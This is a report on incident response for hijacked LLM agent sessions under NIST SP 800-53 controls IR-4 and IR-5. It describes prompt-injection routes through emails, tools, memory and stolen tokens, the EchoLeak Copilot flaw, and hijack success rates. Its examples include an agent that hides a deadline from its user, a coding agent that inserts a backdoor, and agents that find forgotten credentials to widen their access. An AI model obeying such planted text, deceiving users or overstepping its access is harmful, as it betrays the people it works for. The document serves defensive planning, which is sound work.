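# Responding to a hijacked LLM agent session under NIST SP 800-53 controls IR-4 and IR-5

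## Agent sessions, how they are hijacked, and what SP 800-53 is

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. It may read a mailbox, edit a code repository or query a customer database. Because agents have access rights and work on material that strangers can write, an outsider can use an agent against its owner by feeding it the right text or stealing its access. If that happens, security staff have to stop the agent, cut off its access, find out what it did and return it to service safely.

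Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the rules for such a response at US federal agencies and many of their suppliers. The two most important entries for a hijacked agent are IR-4, on handling incidents, and IR-5, on tracking and documenting them. NIST wrote both for information systems in general, years before LLM agents existed, so organisations that run agents have to work out what they require in that setting.

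### The parts of a session

Responders deal with an agent session, which is one continuous run of an agent, with its instructions, context, memory, tool connections and credentials. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send an email or delete a file by itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, therefore includes in its definition of an agent the "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. ("Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) Larger systems also contain sub-agents, which do parts of the job for a main agent, and software that coordinates them.

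The scaffolding assembles what the model reads. System instructions, which the developer or operator writes, set the agent's role and limits. The context is everything the model reads at a given moment, including those instructions, the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier steps. Memory consists of notes that the scaffolding stores and reloads, sometimes weeks later in another session. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as a mail search or a command line. Most tools use a tool credential, which is any token, key, role or delegated permission that lets the agent act on another system.

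Suppose a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The scaffolding puts the request into the context, together with the system instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a short structured text that names the tool for listing the inbox and supplies its arguments. This text has no effect outside the session until the scaffolding reads it, applies whatever checks the operator has configured, attaches the credential and sends the call to the mail server. The server verifies that the credential is valid and covers the operation, then returns the messages. The scaffolding adds them to the context as more text, and the model reads them and produces either another tool call or a final answer. A single request may lead to dozens of these rounds, and the user commonly looks only at the final answer.

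### Routes to a hijack

The weak point in that loop is the return of the messages. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the problem to the design of current agents, which generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the research, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the model treats untrusted content as a directive. Prompt injection exploits this failure. An attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, and the agent follows them.

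*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) includes the email assistant among its test scenarios. The inbox contains a fake marketing email that instructs the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the agent makes the extra tool call and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that omits the deadline.

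An attacker can also tamper with the session's tools and memory. The model reads tool descriptions as text, so whoever controls a tool's server can add instructions to them, or alter the tool's code so that a seemingly harmless call does something extra. A false memory entry is harder for responders to deal with, because it can steer later sessions after the email that planted it is gone, and restarting the agent loads it again. In systems with several agents, malicious information can also spread from one agent to another, which Xu and colleagues list as a separate threat family.

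An attacker who steals the session's token does not need to deceive the model. A session token is a string that proves to a service that its holder has already logged in. If it leaks through a log file or an infected laptop, the thief can use it from another machine to give the running agent new instructions or call its tools directly, depending on what the token gives access to. Defences that screen text for planted instructions do not prevent this. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" only for attacks through planted instructions. "Hijacked session" is broader and means any session whose actions an outsider is steering, whether through planted instructions, a tampered tool or stolen access.

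### Why the actions look legitimate

All of these routes end in tool calls with valid credentials. The mail server in the example can check that the assistant is allowed to mark messages as read, but not why it made the call. The server's log will show the usual account performing a usual operation, without the failed passwords or unfamiliar programs that reveal many conventional intruders. A stolen token may be used from an unfamiliar network address, but planted instructions leave no such trace because the calls come from the agent's normal machine.

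The harmful act can also be closely related to the assigned work. Dziemian and colleagues designed their scenarios this way. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a backdoor into the same codebase. The researchers note that most agent interfaces show a history of tool calls, but that its length and complexity make it very hard for a person to inspect.

A session's valid credentials also limit the damage a hijacking can do. The session's reach is everything those credentials allowed it to read or change, whether or not it did. An assistant that works with an employee's own permissions can sometimes reach most of what the employee can open.

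EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows all this in a widely used product. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered the flaw. They found that an attacker needed only to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the message while scanning the mailbox in the background, gathered sensitive internal data as instructed, and hid where the instructions had come from. The employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot's access rules limited it to data the employee was entitled to see, but heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that this data could include sensitive content.

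EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and there are no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, largely because it did not count effects beyond Copilot itself. Aim found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, further problems emerged in May, and the flaw was made public in June. Customers could not have patched Copilot themselves during those months because it is a hosted service. An organisation that had discovered such an attack in its own mailboxes would have had to rely mainly on restricting the assistant's access or turning it off.

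### How often hijacks succeed

In January 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of agent hijacking. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and places instructions for a harmful one in the data it will read while working. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting known attacks.

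The strongest existing attack worked against that model in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for it, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others. The new attacks raised the success rate to 81% and also worked in the other three environments. Repeated attempts raised the success rate too. Across five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, the average was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

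Those numbers are for a model that its developer has long since replaced. Newer models are much better at resisting attacks already in circulation. Dziemian and colleagues studied a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the centre's part in the study. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. These rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's 81%, because they count every failed attempt by every participant and because most scenarios required the agent both to do the harm and to hide it from the user. The contest also favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues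 therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and they do not estimate how often real attacks occur.

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), a benchmark of planted instructions in web content, is a closer match to the 2025 design. It compares fixed attacks with attacks revised against each target, on 1,024 tasks and seven agents. The fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times based on the agent's behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. The table gives the success rates of the revised attacks against four of the agents, rounded to whole percentages.

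| Agent's model | All goals | Goal affects only the agent's answer | Goal is a change in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 97% | 84% |

The right-hand column matters most for planning a response, because someone later has to find and undo any change made in an application. Results in this column vary widely by model. Sonnet 5 fell to about one such attack in thirteen, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to more than four in five. As with the contest, these results aren't directly comparable with those from January 2025, because attackers had 64 revisions per task, while CAISI made single attempts. The pattern is still the same, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports it again for fall 2026. It found that some recent models yield to fewer than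 1% of attacks carried over from the contest platform, but that models still fall to attacks that adapt. A low score against known attacks is therefore a weak reason to go without a response plan.

### The vocabulary of SP 800-53

SP 800-53 groups its requirements into families, each with a two-letter code, such as IR for incident response. A control is one numbered requirement, such as IR-4, and a control enhancement is a numbered addition that strengthens it, such as IR-4(1). FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)* reproduces all 40 controls and enhancements in the IR family from version 5.2.0 of SP 800-53. Its notation is slightly different, so IR-4(1) appears as IR-04 (01). Fifteen of the 40 are enhancements to IR-4, and one is an enhancement to IR-5.

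Few organisations need all of them. An agency first rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause for each system as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the system's impact level. This rating determines the baseline, the set of controls required for a system at that level, which the agency then tailors to its circumstances. Many controls also contain organization-defined parameters, blanks that the organisation must fill in. IR-6, for example, requires staff to report suspected incidents within an "organization-defined time period", which may be an hour or a week. Two organisations can therefore satisfy the same control and respond at very different speeds, so a reviewer has to check the values as well as the control numbers.

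The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and the mandatory NIST standards under it require federal agencies to select their controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, including for systems that contractors run on their behalf. National security systems follow separate rules. The catalogue applies to cloud suppliers through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets the security requirements for cloud services that agencies use. FedRAMP now sorts its baselines into Classes B, C and D, with the fewest incident response requirements in B and the most in D. IR-4 and IR-5 apply in all three. Everyone else adopts SP 800-53 by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

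None of the 40 incident response entries mentions LLM agents. The usual remedy is an overlay, a published adaptation of the SP 800-53 controls to one kind of system. NIST's project page for a planned series of overlays, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, names five uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of its October 2026 update, the page lists a general concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

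### "SI" in recent federal documents

NIST's project had "AI" in its title until October 2026. The title changed because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new name applies to whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. An "SI agent" in a federal document therefore means any AI agent, although in ordinary technical usage "superintelligence" means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

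Both terms will remain in use for some time. NIST has not changed its earlier publications, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found the two terms side by side on several departments' websites in December. Anyone searching for guidance should try both, along with CAISI's new name in the October guidance, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In SP 800-53, however, "SI" has long stood for another control family, System and Information Integrity. SI-4 in an incident plan is the control on system monitoring, and it applies whether or not the system contains any AI.

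## What IR-4 and IR-5 require when the system is an agent

IR-4 has four lettered clauses, and IR-5 is a single sentence. Version 5.2.0 of the catalogue, which FedRAMP reproduces, uses the same wording for both as the 2020 edition, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The discussion under each control in that edition explains the requirement without adding to it. An organisation has to decide what each clause means for its agents and put the answer in its incident response plan.

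### The four clauses of IR-4

Clause a requires an incident handling capability that follows the plan and includes "preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, and recovery". For an agent, staff must be able to carry out each phase on a session. In the case of the email assistant that obeyed a fake marketing email, preparation means that responders already know which credentials the assistant holds. In detection and analysis, someone compares its tool calls with what the user asked for. Containment stops the session and cuts off its access to the mailbox. Eradication removes the fake email and anything it left in the assistant's memory, and recovery restores the altered messages and puts the assistant back to work. A plan written for laptops and servers may not cover these steps. For example, reinstalling a laptop does not remove a false memory entry from a supplier's servers.

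The clause applies to "incidents". *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. A hijack meets this definition even if every credential is valid, because the outsider has no authority to direct the agent.

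A planted instruction that the agent ignored is less clearly an incident. In its discussion of IR-4, NIST counts receiving suspicious emails that can contain malicious code as a suspected incident, but planted instructions are usually ordinary prose rather than code. Unless the plan names them, an analyst may reasonably file an email containing one as spam, and the organisation will miss a sign that someone is targeting its agents.

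Federal agencies must also decide whether an incident is a breach, NIST's term for an incident involving personally identifiable information. The definition includes cases where an unauthorised person "potentially accesses" such information. After a hijack, an agency may therefore have to assess all the personal data the session could reach, including records the agent is not known to have opened.

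Clause b requires coordination with contingency planning, which covers how the organisation keeps working when a system fails. If an agent sorts incoming benefit claims, the contingency plan should state who will sort them by hand and how long those people can keep it up. Revoking a token that several agents use stops all of them. A contingency plan that lists the agent and everything that shares its credentials would therefore be good evidence for this clause, especially with a record that staff have tried the manual process.

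Under clause c, an organisation must feed lessons from "ongoing" incident handling into its procedures, training and testing, and must implement the resulting changes. "Ongoing" means it shouldn't wait for the case to close. Nelson and colleagues give the same advice, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. With an agent, the most obvious lesson is the planted text, which testers can add to the checks they run before each release. The exact text makes a weak test because attackers can reword it, as they did in *BrowseSafe++*, so testers should include variants. They should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. An assessor would look for a dated change to a procedure or test that cites the incident behind it.

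Clause d requires the "rigor, intensity, scope, and results" of incident handling to be comparable and predictable across the organisation. NIST added it in Revision 5, according to the change notes from Open Security Architecture. The clause governs the response to an incident, which people can make consistent even though a model can respond differently to the same input. Two teams with similar hijacks should collect the same evidence, revoke the same kinds of credentials and arrive at similar severity ratings. A common procedure can achieve this if it bases severity on what the session could access and the actions it recorded.

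The model's variability makes it harder for responders to confirm the cause of a suspected attack by replaying it. CAISI's repeated attempts showed that an attack that fails once may work later, so a single failed replay proves little. If a planted instruction works in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that ten replays all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same email because one replayed it once and the other thirty times. To satisfy clause d, the procedure should set the number of replays and treat the logged tool calls as the main evidence.

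### The single sentence of IR-5

The full text of IR-5 (Incident Monitoring) is "Track and document incidents." The control is about keeping records, though its title is easy to misread as a requirement to watch live sessions, which SI-4 covers. NIST expects the records to cover each incident, its current status, and whatever the organisation needs for forensics and for studying trends. A log of tool calls or a dashboard of blocked prompts does not satisfy IR-5 by itself, because someone still has to open a record, connect it to the sessions involved and keep its status up to date.

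Making that connection is the hard part with agents, because one poisoned document can hijack sessions belonging to several users, and keep doing so for weeks if the instructions get into memory. An organisation that opens a separate ticket for each complaint may record a few minor oddities and never recognise the incident. NIST includes user complaints among the sources of incident information, and they deserve more weight than usual here because the person who missed the contract deadline may be the only one who noticed anything wrong.

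### Which enhancements apply

SP 800-53B, a companion volume, sets the baselines. NIST Mapper's *Incident Handling (IR-4)*, an independent index of the catalogue, shows which baselines include IR-4 and its enhancements. The table compares these baselines with FedRAMP's classes for the enhancements most relevant to agents. The examples have no official standing. Where an enhancement has no blank to fill in, the last column describes something that would help satisfy it.

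| Enhancement | NIST baseline | FedRAMP class | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-4(1) Automated handling processes | Moderate, high | C, D | Mechanism: a case system that opens a ticket from an agent alert and saves the session's context and tool calls |
| IR-4(2) Dynamic reconfiguration | None | D | Component: the gateway that forwards tool calls. Change: make a session read-only within five minutes |
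| IR-4(3) Continuity of operations | None | None | Incident class: hijack of a customer-service agent. Action: staff answer the queue by hand |
| IR-4(4) Information correlation | High | D | No blank. Search all sessions for the same planted text |
| IR-4(5) Automatic disabling | None | None | Violation: an attempt to send customer records to an unapproved address |
| IR-4(6) Insider threats | None | D | No blank. A procedure for employees who plant instructions in shared documents |
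| IR-4(9) Dynamic response capability | None | None | Capability: a spare version of the agent with no memory and read-only tools |
| IR-4(10) Supply chain coordination | None | None | No blank. Agreed contacts at the model's supplier and at the operator of each outside tool |
| IR-4(12) Malicious code and forensic analysis | None | None | No blank. Examine planted text, memory entries and altered tools in isolation |
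| IR-4(13) Behaviour analysis | None | None | Environment: a decoy mailbox that no real task requires an agent to open |
| IR-5(1) Automated tracking and analysis | High | D | Mechanism: an incident database that links each incident to its sessions |

Eight of these eleven enhancements are not in any NIST baseline. An organisation with a moderate-impact system needs only IR-4(1) from the table. It can comply fully without a way to disable an agent automatically, an arrangement with the model's supplier or an analysis of the text that caused the hijack.

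IR-4(2) is a good first addition because it allows responses short of a shutdown. NIST's examples are changes to router rules, access lists and firewall filters. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a change to the tools a session may call. NIST also expects organisations to set time frames for such changes, whereas the base control has no deadline for containment. Organisations need to plan IR-4(3) and IR-4(5) together, since an agent that switches itself off may halt the service that the continuity plan protects.

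IR-4(10) matters because most organisations rent the model from a supplier. Victims of an attack through a flaw like EchoLeak would depend on that supplier for the fix and possibly for evidence. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may spot malicious activity before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. They recommend that the contract define each side's responsibilities, including whether the provider may immediately deactivate a service to contain an incident.

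IR-4(12) covers malicious code and "other residual artifacts", which can include a planted email or a memory entry. NIST advises analysing these carefully in an isolated environment. For planted text, that means using a model with no working tool credentials, because pasting the text into an ordinary assistant may set off the attack again. IR-4(13) covers the study of suspicious behaviour, including in decoy environments. A decoy mailbox is easy to set up, and an agent opening it is an unusually clear sign of a hijack.

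### What FedRAMP's classes mean

For IR-4 and IR-5, Class B has the same requirements as the low baseline and Class C the same as the moderate one. Class D has everything in the high baseline plus IR-4(2) and IR-4(6). The two scales are not equivalent, though. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* describes the classes as only loosely aligned with the NIST baselines, partly because providers and agencies can both tailor their controls.

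An impact level reflects potential harm to the agency, whereas a class describes how much information a cloud provider supplies about its security. FedRAMP stresses that a higher class does not mean a more secure service. It presumes that Class B is adequate for most low-impact systems, Class C for most low- or moderate-impact systems, and Class D for most systems at any level. Class A, the lowest, is for pilots and uses with very little risk.

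An agency that buys a hosted agent should therefore rate its own system first and then check what evidence the provider offers for each incident control. No class includes IR-4(5) or IR-4(10), so an agency that wants either has to raise it with the provider and preferably write it into the contract.

### What counts as the system

IR-4(5) requires a way to disable "the system", which could mean the model, the session or the whole application. The model is too narrow because it holds no credentials. Customers also can't switch off a hosted model, which usually serves many of them. A session is too short-lived, because an agency has to give each system an owner, an impact level and a security plan, which isn't sensible for something that lasts ten minutes.

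When the system is an agent, it is best understood as the whole application, made up of the scaffolding, tools, memory and credentials. A hosted model is an outside component. FedRAMP treats commercial cloud services in much the same way, as components that agencies use within their own systems. NIST's (2026) outline of security controls for predictive AI likewise advises organisations to include the AI software, data pipelines and model settings when they record a system's configuration.

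The session is still the best unit for the response. If an application serves 500 employees and one person's session is hijacked, disabling the whole system cuts off the other 499. IR-4(5) requires a "configurable" capability to disable the system, which arguably leaves room for a more limited response. An organisation could stop the affected session first and disable the application only if several sessions show the same signs. The plan should define "system", or two responders may disable very different things.

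Drawing the boundary around the application leaves out most of what the agent can damage. The mail server, code repository and customer database normally belong to other owners. Multi-agent systems add to the problem. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes them as agents that coordinate their actions with limited human supervision, and those agents may belong to different departments. The response plan should therefore list the owner of every system the agent's credentials can reach.

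### Whether a hijacked agent is an insider threat

A hijacked agent misuses valid access, as a dishonest employee does, so some methods for catching such employees also work on agents. Security staff can compare an agent's activity with its usual pattern and check whether it still needs all its permissions.

The comparison to an insider threat no longer fits once the investigation begins. Under IR-4(7), which supplements IR-4(6), NIST expects coordination with human resources, personnel offices and legal counsel, among others. Those offices deal with people, who have motives and employment records, but the person behind a hijack is commonly an outsider. Treating the incident as an insider threat can also do harm, because an agent's tool calls often carry the name of the employee it was working for, and the investigation is then likely to begin with someone who did nothing wrong.

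It is therefore better to treat a hijack as an external attack unless the evidence suggests that an employee planted the instructions or stole the token. If it does, IR-4(6) applies in its ordinary sense. IR-4(13) allows the same analysis of unusual behaviour without assuming who is responsible.

### The older phases and the Cybersecurity Framework

The phases in IR-4 match those in the 2012 edition of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. That edition arranged them in a cycle, with lessons from each incident feeding into preparation for the next. The April 2025 revision explains that the cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two, so a separate team could handle them as they arose. Incidents are now frequent and far more damaging, so the revision makes response part of everyday cybersecurity risk management.

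It does so by adopting the six Functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, along with much of an organisation's other security work. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Lessons from all six feed continuously into Improvement, a category within Identify. The table matches IR-4 with the new scheme.

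| IR-4 | CSF 2.0 | Example for a hijacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | List the agent's credentials and decide who may stop it |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with Improvement | Compare the tool calls with the user's request |
| Containment and eradication | Respond, with Improvement | Stop the session, revoke its credentials and remove the planted text |
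| Recovery | Recover, with Improvement | Undo unwanted changes and restart with clean memory |
| Lessons learned (clause c) | Improvement | Add variants of the attack to the release tests |

The two schemes are compatible, and Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever suits them. A plan with the older headings can still satisfy IR-4. The more important change for agents is that the new edition no longer explains how to carry out a response. Nelson and colleagues decided that the details change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for a single static publication. IR-4 lists SP 800-61 as a reference, but the new edition does not give the steps for stopping an agent.

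### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST has begun to apply the Framework to AI in a preliminary draft, IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the Framework's outcomes for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They propose a priority for each outcome, from 1 (highest) to 3 (lowest).

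Their advice on containment is split between two columns of the same table. In the column on securing AI systems, they note that incidents initiated by AI can move faster than people, which makes containment more important, but that the methods "remain the same". In the column on AI for defence, they recommend rapidly disabling the autonomy or privileges of a compromised agent. That step is as necessary for a hijacked email assistant as for a security agent, but a reader who consulted only the column on securing AI would miss it.

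Megas and colleagues see a greater need for change in investigation. They give root-cause analysis priority 1 and warn that attacks on AI may require new expertise, tools and methods. They also call for new incident categories and for criteria to validate reports of AI-related incidents. Their recovery options range from restoring a backup or updating credentials to retraining the model. Retraining can fix a corrupted model, but prompt injection normally leaves the model unchanged, so responders to a hijacked session will more often need to update credentials and repair memory and data.

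NIST's December 2025 draft refers to IR-4 for both containment and eradication, so an organisation can use it to interpret the control, although the draft is not binding. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later in the year. The December 2025 version still appears to be the latest.

### Where the overlays stand

The overlays will be more directly useful, because they adapt the SP 800-53 controls themselves. NIST published the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and the annotated outline on 8 January 2026, and its project page lists no newer draft. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, changing its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS.

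In the January outline, NIST planned an introductory volume, IR 8605, and four volumes of overlays. IR 8605D, planned for release last, is meant to cover single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST intended to publish drafts of the introduction and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. Neither draft was on the project page in October, so organisations should not count on having the agent volume soon.

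The outline does show that an overlay can recommend parameter values, change the wording and add technical guidance for each control. NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level and that the organisation already implements the moderate baseline, although it has invited comments on this. If the agent volume keeps this assumption, organisations will start with IR-4, IR-4(1) and IR-5, and NIST will have to add any other enhancements it thinks agents need. The controls proposed so far for predictive AI include none from the incident response family. That list is a poor guide to IR 8605D, because it is incomplete and predictive systems generally do not act through tools as agents do.

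### Do the existing controls already cover agents?

There is a good case that the existing controls are adequate for agents. NIST regards the SP 800-53 controls as a common foundation for managing risks to AI systems, with methods similar to those for any other software. IR-4 requires containment without prescribing how, and the legal definition of an incident depends on harm and authority, whatever the technology. New controls for agents could also do harm if they led organisations to run a separate response process, since a single hijack may involve mailboxes, databases and employee accounts that the existing team already handles.

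However, the broad wording of IR-4 and IR-5 lets an organisation comply on paper while leaving an agent's credentials active, since neither control mentions revocation or sets a deadline for it. NIST's examples, such as router rules and network packet capture, direct attention away from planted text and memory. In the January outline, NIST asked reviewers to identify gaps and allowed for entirely new controls.

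The evidence suggests that the catalogue has a suitable control or enhancement for most of the work, but the baselines omit many of the useful ones, and the catalogue doesn't suggest values suited to an agent for the parameters it leaves blank. An organisation can fix both problems without waiting for IR 8605D. It should tailor its baseline by selecting the enhancements it needs and setting its own time limits for stopping sessions and revoking credentials.

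### How an assessor tests the controls

SP 800-53A is the companion volume on assessment. NIST explains that its purpose is to establish whether controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome, which a checklist alone cannot show. NIST calls the procedures a starting point, so assessors can adapt them without waiting for an agent-specific version.

The assessment procedures use three methods: examine, interview and test. AT&T's *Apx M8 Incident Response High Impact* (2018), a worksheet based on an earlier edition of these procedures, shows how they apply to IR-4. The assessor examines the incident response policy and procedures, interviews the people who handle incidents, and tests the handling capability. The worksheet predates clause d, so an assessor using Revision 5 must also check that the handling is consistent.

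For an agent, the documents to examine include the response plan, the contingency plan and the values the organisation has set for the controls' parameters. Records of past incidents or drills are more revealing. The assessor can pick one and compare it with the session's tool-call log to check that it accounts for every credential the session held. A missing revocation time may mean that the record is incomplete or that nobody revoked the credential.

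Interviews show whether staff can use the plan. An assessor might ask the person on night duty how to stop a particular session, who must approve it and which credentials would still work afterwards. Asking another team the same questions is a simple check on clause d. The agent's business owner should be able to explain how the work would continue without the agent, which is relevant to clause b.

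The assessor can place a harmless instruction in a document and have the agent read it in a test environment. The model may ignore the instruction, so the assessor should have a script ready to make the tool calls it would have triggered, using the agent's test credentials. This gives responders suspicious activity to find and contain. Once they report the session contained, the assessor tries each credential again. If any still works, containment was incomplete, and the time until it stops working is the residual exposure.

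## Preparing: inventory, authority, logs and drills

IR-4 requires preparation but does not list what to prepare. According to Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* (2026), many organisations have well-tested plans for ransomware and stolen credentials, but few have updated them for AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop, lists an update to SP 800-61 as an area for future work. For now, teams have to decide what to prepare themselves. The practical order is to list the agents, decide who may stop them, set up the logs and then rehearse.

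### What the 2026 guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ACSC), CISA, NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes, give each agent its own identity and as few privileges as possible, and test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromise. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An email assistant that can open confidential attachments exceeds that limit, so its owner has more reason than most to prepare. The agencies set no figures, such as how long to keep logs or how quickly a stop must take effect.

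The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten voluntary practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, and NSA (2026) encourages everyone who uses the technology to adopt them. The guidance mainly covers agents that misbehave without anyone directing them to, so a hijack falls outside its central definition of an incident. Most of its first stage, Prepare, is still useful against hijacks, because in both cases someone has to stop an agent quickly.

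Practice 1 covers technical controls. Developers should limit each agent's access to what its task needs, run it on single-use infrastructure where possible, and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. They should also find and restrict the ways an agent's activity could persist, document how they intend to respond to defined scenarios, and build mechanisms to block or terminate an agent quickly. The practice also includes preventing copies of the model's weights, which matters little to an organisation that rents its model. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, advice that matters to every organisation.

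Practice 2, which covers people, calls for severity criteria, drills, independent auditors and evaluators, and a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Organisations that use agents but don't develop them could easily overlook the reporting channel. They need one because a customer may be the first to notice when a hijacked assistant starts sending strange messages.

### The inventory

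*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) reports that the incident response team at Amazon Web Services saw the fastest responses from customers who had prepared in three areas: the identities that software uses, the logs, and decisions about containment. Saul gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible. AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never reach the organisation's list of assets, so when one is compromised, nobody knows what it gives access to or how to revoke it.

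An inventory entry should therefore cover the whole application and not just the model. The one below is for a fictional email assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarises mail, drafts replies and labels messages for 500 employees |
| Business owner | Head of office services; the deputy covers absences |
| Technical owner | Office automation team, with a 24-hour telephone number |
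| Model supplier | Supplier's name, model version, security contact and contract number |
| Tools | Search, read, label and draft mail; read the calendar; search the customer database |
| Memory stores | One store per employee, plus a shared store of customer names |
| Sub-agents | Attachment reader, which returns text to the main agent |
| Scheduled jobs | A summary for every employee at 07:00 |
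| Dependent systems | Reminder agent, which acts on the labels the assistant adds |
| Work during a stoppage | Employees read their own mail; two clerks check the shared customer mailbox |

The credentials need their own table, because different teams usually control them.

| Credential | What it allows | Expires after | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token, one per employee | Use of that employee's mailbox and calendar | 1 hour | Mail administrators |
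| Refresh token, one per employee | Obtaining new access tokens | 90 days | Mail administrators |
| Customer database key, also used by the reminder agent | Reading every customer record | Never | Database team |
| Memory store role | Reading and changing all memory entries | Never | Cloud team |
| Scheduler account | Starting a session for any employee | Never | Identity team |
| Model supplier's key | Sending requests to the model | Never | Office automation team |

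Readers can spot three problems in this entry before an incident happens. The scheduler will start 500 new sessions at 07:00, even if someone stopped every session the night before. Revoking the database key will also disable the reminder agent. Five teams control the credentials, but the entry lists a night phone number for only one of them.

The hardest part of the inventory is finding all the agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, points out that people often run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which makes it difficult to keep central records. It also warns that agents can find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If a coding agent can read a configuration file containing a database password, that password belongs in the agent's inventory entry, even though nobody meant the agent to have it.

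ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key not on the register. Denying access does more to keep the register accurate, because an unregistered agent won't work. But introducing this abruptly could stop legitimate work, so a team might first log unregistered agents for a month and contact their owners. Saul suggests starting with a single system. The best candidate is the agent whose credentials reach the most sensitive data.

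### One identity per agent, and ideally per session

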